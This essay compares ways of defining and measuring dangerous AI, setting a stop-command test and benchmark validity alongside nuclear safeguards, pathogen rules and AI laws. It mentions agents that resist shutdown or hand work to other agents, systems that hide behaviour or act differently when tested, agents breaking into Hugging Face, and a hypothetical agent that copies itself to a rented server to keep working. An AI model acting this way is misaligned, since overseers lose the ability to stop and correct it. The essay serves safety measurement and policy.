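A team might choose a narrow systematized concept in which an agent is uncontrollable to the extent that it keeps working on a task after an authorised person tells it to stop. This definition doesn't cover escape or dependence, and the team should say so.

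For the indicator, the team could send a stop command halfway through a coding task and record whether the agent does anything more to the project after reading the command. The team must also decide which tasks to use. A companion paper to Wallach and colleagues' work, *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), describes every measurement as finding the amount of a concept in instances from some population. Here the population might be the ordinary coding jobs a company gives its agents. A result from these jobs might not hold for an agent that runs a bank's payments.

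Suppose the agent carries on after being told to stop in 30 of 1,000 runs, a score of 3%. To find out what this score means, the team could send a harmless instruction at the same point in other runs, such as a request to switch to British spelling. If the agent ignores that about 3% of the time too, it is probably just bad at noticing new instructions. If it almost never ignores the harmless request, the team has better evidence that it resists being stopped. This comparison checks what measurement theorists call discriminant validity, which is whether a test separates the intended concept from a different one.

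The results might also show that the concept needs revising. Suppose an agent stops at once, but has already asked another agent to finish the job. This would be perfect obedience under the team's definition, which seems wrong, especially since the agents in the Hugging Face incident did pass work to one another. The team could amend the definition so that anything the agent has started must also stop, but would then have to change the indicator and rerun the test.

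Another team could measure how well overseers predict what an agent will do next, and call agents with unpredictable behaviour uncontrollable. Both tests might be valid even if they ranked the agents differently. A governing definition could settle which team gets to use the word "uncontrollable", which would matter if a law used the word, but it wouldn't make either test more accurate.

So the commenter is right that a test needs at least a provisional definition of what it measures. But the team in this example did not use a definition of dangerous AI, and a team testing for help with chemical weapons could ignore the first team's definition of "uncontrollable".

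### How often benchmarks define what they measure

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well language-model benchmarks meet this more modest requirement. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

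The reviewers answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering the concept it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions its builders drew. GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and answers are scored on whether they exactly match the correct one.

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined the concept. Of those definitions, 52.2% had wide agreement. The other 47.8% concerned concepts with many possible definitions or no clear one, such as "harmlessness". Combining these figures, about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most people would accept, 37% had one that people might dispute, and 22% had none. (Bean and colleagues also once give the 47.8% as a share of all the benchmarks, which would make disputed concepts more common.)

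Deciding whether people agree on a definition takes judgement. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their average agreement across the questions was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review is also only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities, because it covers language-model benchmarks in general and leaves out tests that companies released without formal peer review.

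Still, the results suggest that writing a definition is the easier part of building a benchmark. More than three quarters of the papers had one, but only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A shared definition of dangerous AI would not by itself fix these problems.

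Bean and colleagues agree with the commenter that the builders of a single benchmark should define the concept before turning it into tasks. Where the definition is disputed, they suggest at least saying what the concept excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. They also recommend measuring the parts of a complex concept separately. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the concept had several parts.

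### When there is no second round

Someone who wants a definition first has a strong reply to the history of the thermometer. A thermometer maker who was wrong about boiling water could repeat the experiment. Every correction depended on an observation that revealed the mistake and on people who survived to learn from it. If testers wrongly clear a system that then causes human extinction, nobody will be left to improve the test. People have to be right about a danger like this beforehand, so they should work out as carefully as they can what they are trying to prevent.

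The thermometer readings also show that learning only from the low end of a scale can mislead. While the mercury thermometer rises from 0 to 25, the water thermometer rises by only 5. Someone who had seen only those readings might expect the water thermometer to rise by 20 over the whole range, but it rises by 100. A test that works well for small failures could be just as inaccurate for large ones.

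This reply shows that trial and error isn't enough, but not that a definition would do better. Nobody has checked the definition against a catastrophe either, and writing it before the tests doesn't change that. The commenter's sketch of a definition looked reasonable but left out a model that designs chemical weapons for a terrorist. People find such gaps by comparing a definition with particular cases, so a definition they stop revising could be more dangerous than a provisional one.

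Irreversibility is a better argument for caution than for combining all the worst outcomes into one definition. It is a good reason to set conservative red lines, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend, and to describe those outcomes in advance.

Testers can repeat some parts of a catastrophe, though not the whole sequence of events that ends in disaster. For example, they can send an agent a stop command thousands of times and correct the test after each batch.

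### Can near misses stand in?

Researchers can check a test against near misses instead of catastrophes. If a test clears an agent, and the agent then ignores a stop command in an office and deletes some files, the test has failed, but people can still fix the test. They can use incidents like this to correct tests for the separate steps towards a catastrophe, and the incidents happen in real conditions that a laboratory may not reproduce.

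Minor incidents are much less useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Airlines can compare near-collisions with collisions because both have happened. Nobody has a comparable ratio for AI incidents and human extinction. A hundred minor incidents might mean that disaster is close, or that people are good at stopping such incidents early.

A near miss may also lack the step that matters most. In the fault tree example, an AI system might earn money, resist shutdown and disrupt a power grid, but be unable to copy itself. That would show that the other three can happen together, but not how soon a system might learn to copy itself or whether people could regain control once it had.

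The number of near misses could fall because systems have become safer or because they have become better at hiding their behaviour, which leaves fewer incidents to find. Testers can partly address this by staging incidents themselves, but a system that recognises the test may behave differently in it.

To recognize an incident as a near miss, people also need some idea of what it nearly led to. An engineer who thinks only about reliability might record an agent ignoring a stop command as just a software bug. This is a good argument for describing loss of control before such an incident happens, though a rough description would probably be enough to make the engineer investigate further.

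Correcting a test requires a more exact description of what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl expected a proposed interpretation of a test to produce specific predictions that observations could contradict. If testers write down beforehand that an agent with a low score will stop when an authorised person tells it to, one incident in an office where such an agent doesn't stop can count against their interpretation. If they say only that the agent is "under control", they can claim after almost any incident that they never meant to rule it out.

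## How do regulators draw such a line, in AI and elsewhere?

The commenter who wanted a red line for AI compared it to the amount of fissile material that is enough for a weapon. Nuclear inspectors have planned their work around such a figure for decades. Critics say the figure is far too high, and in 1994 a spokesman for the inspectors agreed.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear industries to weapons. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope.

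These figures allow for losses in manufacturing and, according to the glossary, should not be confused with critical masses. A significant quantity is a unit for planning inspections, but Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often wrongly describe it as the minimum needed for a weapon.

The agency uses this unit to set two goals for each facility. Inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the whole accounting period. They must also check often enough to conclude that nobody has removed that much abruptly during the year. How often they check depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into weapon parts. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, gives the detection goals that go with the agency's estimates:

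| Material | Estimated time to convert it | Goal for detecting its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran points out that in the first two rows, a country could finish the conversion before inspectors were due to notice anything missing. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries make inspections less frequent than the goals require. So even precise goals derived from a precise definition don't guarantee that anyone will carry out the tests.

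The agency also works backwards, much as the commenter wanted to do for AI. Its analysts look for "acquisition paths", sequences of steps that would give a country one significant quantity of metal suitable for a weapon. In the glossary's example, a country diverts used fuel that it has declared, secretly reprocesses it at a plant that inspectors know about, and turns the plutonium into metal at a site they don't know about. The analysts use such paths to decide what to inspect, without judging whether the country intends to follow one, so the analysis tests capability, not propensity.

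This is probably the best real precedent for the definition-first approach, but its starting definition is very narrow. It describes an amount of material in a particular form, and the agency could derive inspections from that without first defining a dangerous country.

The definition also did not reveal every route. Inspectors used to concentrate on facilities that countries had declared. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities came to light at undeclared locations in some countries, the agency began to consider each country's nuclear activities as a whole, while still using the significant quantity. The definition had been usable all along, but the inspectors had been looking in too few places, just as the analyst in the fault tree example overlooked theft.

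### Why critics want one kilogram

In 1994, Thomas Cochran and a colleague at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called for the agency to cut its figures to one-eighth. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, propose 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. They argue that the agency had assumed an unskilled weapon designer, although many countries were no longer unskilled. They also think the line should be well below the amount needed for a weapon, because a country could take a little material from each of several places.

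They give a simplified example to show what the number does in practice. A plant that makes plutonium fuel reports each year that 15 kg more has gone in than has come out. The operators say this plutonium is stuck in the equipment, and they can measure it there to within about 10%. After $t$ years, the uncertainty in kilograms is

$$0.10 \times 15 \times t = 1.5t$$

The uncertainty approaches 8 kg, the significant quantity, after about five years. Until then, the inspectors have no strong reason to worry. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, they would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out within the first year. The plant and its instruments are the same in both cases, so the difference in timing comes only from the definition.

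The agency's spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high, but that member countries set them. Lowering them could easily double the $68 million it spent on inspections each year. Its head of safeguards was more guarded in a written reply, reprinted by Cochran and Paine, saying that repeated reviews had not found enough reason to change the figures, considering all factors, including cost.

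Cost therefore helps determine what counts as a "significant" amount of plutonium. Similarly, OpenAI requires that a danger be measurable before the company tracks it closely.

Other experts disagreed about how far to lower the line. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government, suggested 4 kg for plutonium, or perhaps somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". He accepted that sophisticated designers could build a weapon with less material, but doubted that terrorists could. The argument was partly about whom the rule should guard against. Moore writes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

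According to Cochran, the agency accepted the international figures as provisional guidelines after 1977, and the 2022 glossary still lists the same figures. Moore estimates that even halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, which makes any change a political matter among countries that already underfund the agency.

So a contested definition can stay in use for decades and still help inspectors. They all work to the same unit, and critics can calculate what a stricter one would cost. The commenter could reasonably want the same for AI. But people still argue about how much plutonium is dangerous, and the number has survived partly because replacing it would be expensive.

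American regulators also have a way to combine different materials into one score. Cochran and Paine describe the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule, under which the strictest security applies once

$$\text{uranium-235} + 2.5 \times (\text{uranium-233} + \text{plutonium}) \geq 5{,}000 \text{ grams}$$

A site with 1 kg of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235 reaches the line exactly, though neither amount would alone. Combining the amounts makes sense because one material can partly replace the other. The three properties in the commenter's sketch can't replace one another this way, because making a system twice as harmful doesn't make it able to copy itself. A single score for dangerous AI would need a different formula, and nobody has the measurements to justify one.

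### Pathogens: a list, then properties, then outcomes

Regulators of biological research have a problem closer to that of AI regulators, because what they regulate can change. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines "gain of function" as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such changes often happen in nature, and scientists also make them deliberately, for example to study how a virus spreads. US officials have tried to single out the few experiments that might start a pandemic.

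One approach is to list what the rules cover. The US government keeps a register of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under special rules, and its first policies on risky research covered certain experiments with a short list of agents. A list is easy to apply because a laboratory manager can check it against what the laboratory holds. But a scientist might make an unlisted virus more dangerous than anything on the list, and the next pandemic might come from a virus that nobody has named yet.

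The other approach, which the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 2017, was to define a potential pandemic pathogen by its properties. A pathogen qualified only if it was likely to be highly transmissible, capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people, and highly virulent. The commenter's sketch is very similar, and it also requires every criterion to be met.

According to the magazine Reason (2025), the review panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Reason also says the panel should have reviewed work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan but never did, although people dispute whether that work met the definition. The definition is hard to apply because somebody has to predict, before an experiment, whether its product will be "highly" transmissible, and a panel can't correct that prediction if the experiment never reaches it.

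In 2024 the U.S. government combined the two approaches in one policy. One category covered experiments that used agents on a longer list and could produce certain worrying results. The other covered research that people could reasonably expect to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, whether or not the pathogen was on the list. The list would make familiar dangers easy to identify, and the definition would cover some of the rest.

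Nobody had much time to find out whether this policy worked. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff understood it, describe it as introduced and then quickly rescinded. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paused projects that might count as dangerous. The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order.

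NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that, under a new rule, the government will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research with a biological agent falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one listed outcome, and is capable of "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, undermining vaccines, and recreating an extinct agent, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

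Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, rightly describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The policy still uses a list, but it lists outcomes instead of organisms. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that most of the seven outcomes were already in a 2004 expert report, and that the policy covers the creation of mirror organisms, which no list of existing pathogens could include. A list of outcomes may well last longer than a list of organisms. This approach is worth copying for AI because the systems change faster than the harms people fear from them.

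The words "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" are also useful because they cover what researchers intend, what they produce and what they might produce by accident. The commenter's sketch covered only capability.

The definition's breadth has drawbacks. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) advises institutions that they must now check all their life sciences research against the definition, not only work that already seems risky. Under a list, most laboratories could quickly see that they had nothing to check. Infectious disease experts also worry that the ban will stop useful work and leave the country less ready for an outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

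The boundary of high-risk research is not obvious either. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, calls the policy "a single, clear standard" that replaces complex and subjective ones. Six weeks later, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommended that agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding what meets the definition. People can read "substantial risk" differently, so they may reach different answers even when they apply a single standard.

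The policy handles some of this uncertainty with a middle category. Research that is only potentially dangerous can still get funding once the institution has weighed its risks and benefits and planned safeguards, and an independent body has reviewed it. Wain-Hobson approves, because he thinks no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do.

### How AI law defines the danger

Legislators have used similar methods for AI. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, combines a harm threshold with a list of routes. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (roughly, one of the most heavily trained) will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

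- it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Because escaping control is only one of the law's three routes to harm, the law also covers the terrorist's chemical-weapons model, which the commenter's sketch left out. It doesn't require a system to replicate itself, and it doesn't define what the three routes have in common beyond the amount of harm.

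SB 53 sets a lower threshold for the events that a company must report than for the risks that it must plan for. Stix and colleagues point out that loss of control is among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report. The loss of control has to cause death or bodily injury to count, but one injured person is enough.

New York's legislators first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They then amended it to follow California's definition closely, so that companies wouldn't have to work with two definitions of catastrophe. Despite this agreement on a definition, the states still differ on what companies must do. A company has 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, but usually 15 days in California.

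Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a different approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in 2025. Stix and colleagues quote its definition of a loss of control scenario, which has seven branches. An AI system meets it if the system does any of the following:

- acts against its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules its designers or operators have set;
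- changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

In a fault tree, the seven branches would sit under an OR gate, so any one of them is enough for a system to count as out of control. Showing that a system is under control would require ruling out all seven. That is hard even for harmless systems. For example, a chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 has acted against its instructions.

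A court might avoid that result by reading the final words about harm to humanity as applying to every branch. The word "otherwise" somewhat supports this reading, but the punctuation suggests that they apply only to the last branch. The difference matters because the bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are. If the words apply only to the last branch, the likelihood for almost any widely used AI system is close to 100%, and Congress would learn nothing from the evaluation. If they apply to every branch, officials would have to decide what harms "humanity" as opposed to some people.

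The broad reading makes more sense to anyone who thinks losing control of an AI is bad even when nothing else goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues mention a view that losing control is itself a harm, partly because it is psychologically harmful. Most writers treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm.

In the EU, companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign must always assess four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The last is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped. Barrett and colleagues quote a list of possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. Self-replication is thus one way in which control might fail, whereas the commenter made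 it part of the definition of danger.

The code also requires a company to look beyond these four risks and list others that its model might pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The company draws on what people know about the model and similar ones, including past incidents. It then decides which of the listed risks are serious and widespread enough to count as systemic, and adds those to the four.

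### One agent under four sets of rules

Suppose a company uses an agent, running on a frontier model, to tidy its stock records. A manager tells the agent to stop. The agent instead copies its software to a rented server and carries on for two more days, until someone closes the account. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup costs $200,000.

| Rule | Does the agent meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California, catastrophic risk | Only if it shows a real chance of much greater harm | It evaded its user's control, but the damage was far below $1 billion |
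| California, loss of control incident | No | Nobody died or suffered an injury |
| New York, catastrophic risk | The same as in California | The definitions are nearly the same |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, unless every branch requires harm to humanity | It disobeyed an instruction and resisted shutdown |
| EU Code, loss of control | Yes, on a literal reading | For two days, people couldn't reliably shut it down |

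Even where the answer is yes, the consequences differ. Under the bill, the agent would be an example of a scenario that officials have to study. Under the EU Code, the company that developed the model would have to consider the incident when assessing the model, but would not necessarily have to withdraw it.

The answers change if the agent instead obeys its owner perfectly, and the owner tells it to persuade millions of people to ignore warnings about a contaminated medicine. Thousands of people die as a result. California's definition would probably not cover this, even though the death toll is far above its threshold. The agent has not helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control, and the crimes on California's list count only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. A company that follows the EU Code would have to assess this risk as harmful manipulation.

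The gradual handover of government to AI is harder for all of them to cover. California's third route doesn't apply because no system evades anyone. Probably none of the senators' seven branches applies either, because the systems follow their instructions and do what their operators want. The EU wording fits best, since officials who can't run a service without AI have arguably lost the ability to shut the AI down. A company that disagreed might still identify the handover as a risk to society as a whole, but only if the people compiling its list thought of it.

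California's $1 billion threshold is also lower than the one on Apollo Research's scale for loss of control, which treats events as only deviations until they cost about $1.4 billion. An incident that cost $1.2 billion could therefore be a catastrophe under California law but a deviation on Apollo's scale. Neither threshold is a mistake, because Apollo wanted to describe how people use the term "loss of control", while California's legislators wanted to decide which risks companies must plan for.

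### Why a law needs an edge

A tester who finds that an agent ignores a stop command in 3% of runs can publish that figure and let readers interpret it. A regulator has to act on it. A company either must file a report or need not, and if it could be fined for not filing, it should be able to tell beforehand which applies. Two companies with the same test result should also be treated the same. So the commenter's fallback to "a question of degrees" would work for a benchmark but not for a law.

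Law can still reflect differences of degree by setting several thresholds. Cochran and Paine describe how the US Department of Energy sorts nuclear material into four categories of protection. Plutonium metal enters the strictest category at 2 kg, but plutonium in less convenient chemical forms does so only at 6 kg. The middle category for biological research has a similar purpose. Somebody will always be just below a threshold, but they will face slightly weaker rules instead of none.

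Regulators can also set a threshold without claiming that danger begins there. The IAEA's head of safeguards told Cochran and Paine that inspectors have some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount of nuclear material, so the assurance they provide is "a continuum", not "a step function". Countries still set a threshold so that inspectors know how hard to look. An AI law could likewise set a conservative threshold that triggers further testing, without implying that a system just below it is safe.

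A fixed line can become outdated, though, even when what it measures stays the same. Plutonium has not changed since 1977, but the critics argue that more people now know how to use it. With AI, both the systems and their users' skills change, and much faster.

The closest thing in AI law to a weight of plutonium is the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks above $10^{25}$. A regulator can check this number without a theory of danger. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed for some dangerous ability halved each year, it would fall to a tenth in

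$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

A model just above California's line would then have an equally capable successor far below it. Legislators expected this problem, so California officials must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model, and the European Commission can change its own threshold. The history of the significant quantity gives reason to doubt that these powers will be enough. The IAEA's member countries could also have changed their figures, but they mostly saw the burden a change would place on them.

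Legislators can instead define the line by what they care about, such as deaths or consequences for society. Such a line goes out of date more slowly, but somebody has to forecast whether a system will cross it. The 2017 rules for pathogens depended on similar forecasts, and few experiments reached the panel. A line based on harm that has already happened needs no forecast, but it comes too late to prevent the first disaster.

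People can also stay below a threshold by splitting up what they do. The IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for a country taking small amounts of nuclear material that add up to a significant quantity. To catch this, inspectors balance the accounts over a whole period as well as checking for sudden losses. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent, because it only covers damage from a single incident. If copies of a model carried out 40 separate thefts of $30 million each, they would take $1.2 billion in total, but the thefts would reach the threshold only if a court treated them as one incident. Such a case is no longer far-fetched, since hundreds of agents have already worked together to break into Hugging Face.

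Changing the rules also creates problems, because guidance takes time to write. When the White House approved the new policy on pathogens, agencies got 120 days to write guidance, and NIH kept the suspect projects paused until its own requirements were ready. Some of those projects had already been waiting since 2025. If AI regulators rewrote their definitions whenever systems changed, companies might spend much of their time under rules that had not yet been fully explained.

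The EU's procedure for finding further risks is a sensible compromise, because a company can add a danger to its list without waiting for anyone to amend the code. Its weakness is that the company decides what to add, and every addition means more work for it. The new rules for pathogens partly remedy this with an independent body that reviews doubtful research, but that body, too, sees only projects that somebody has recognised as doubtful.
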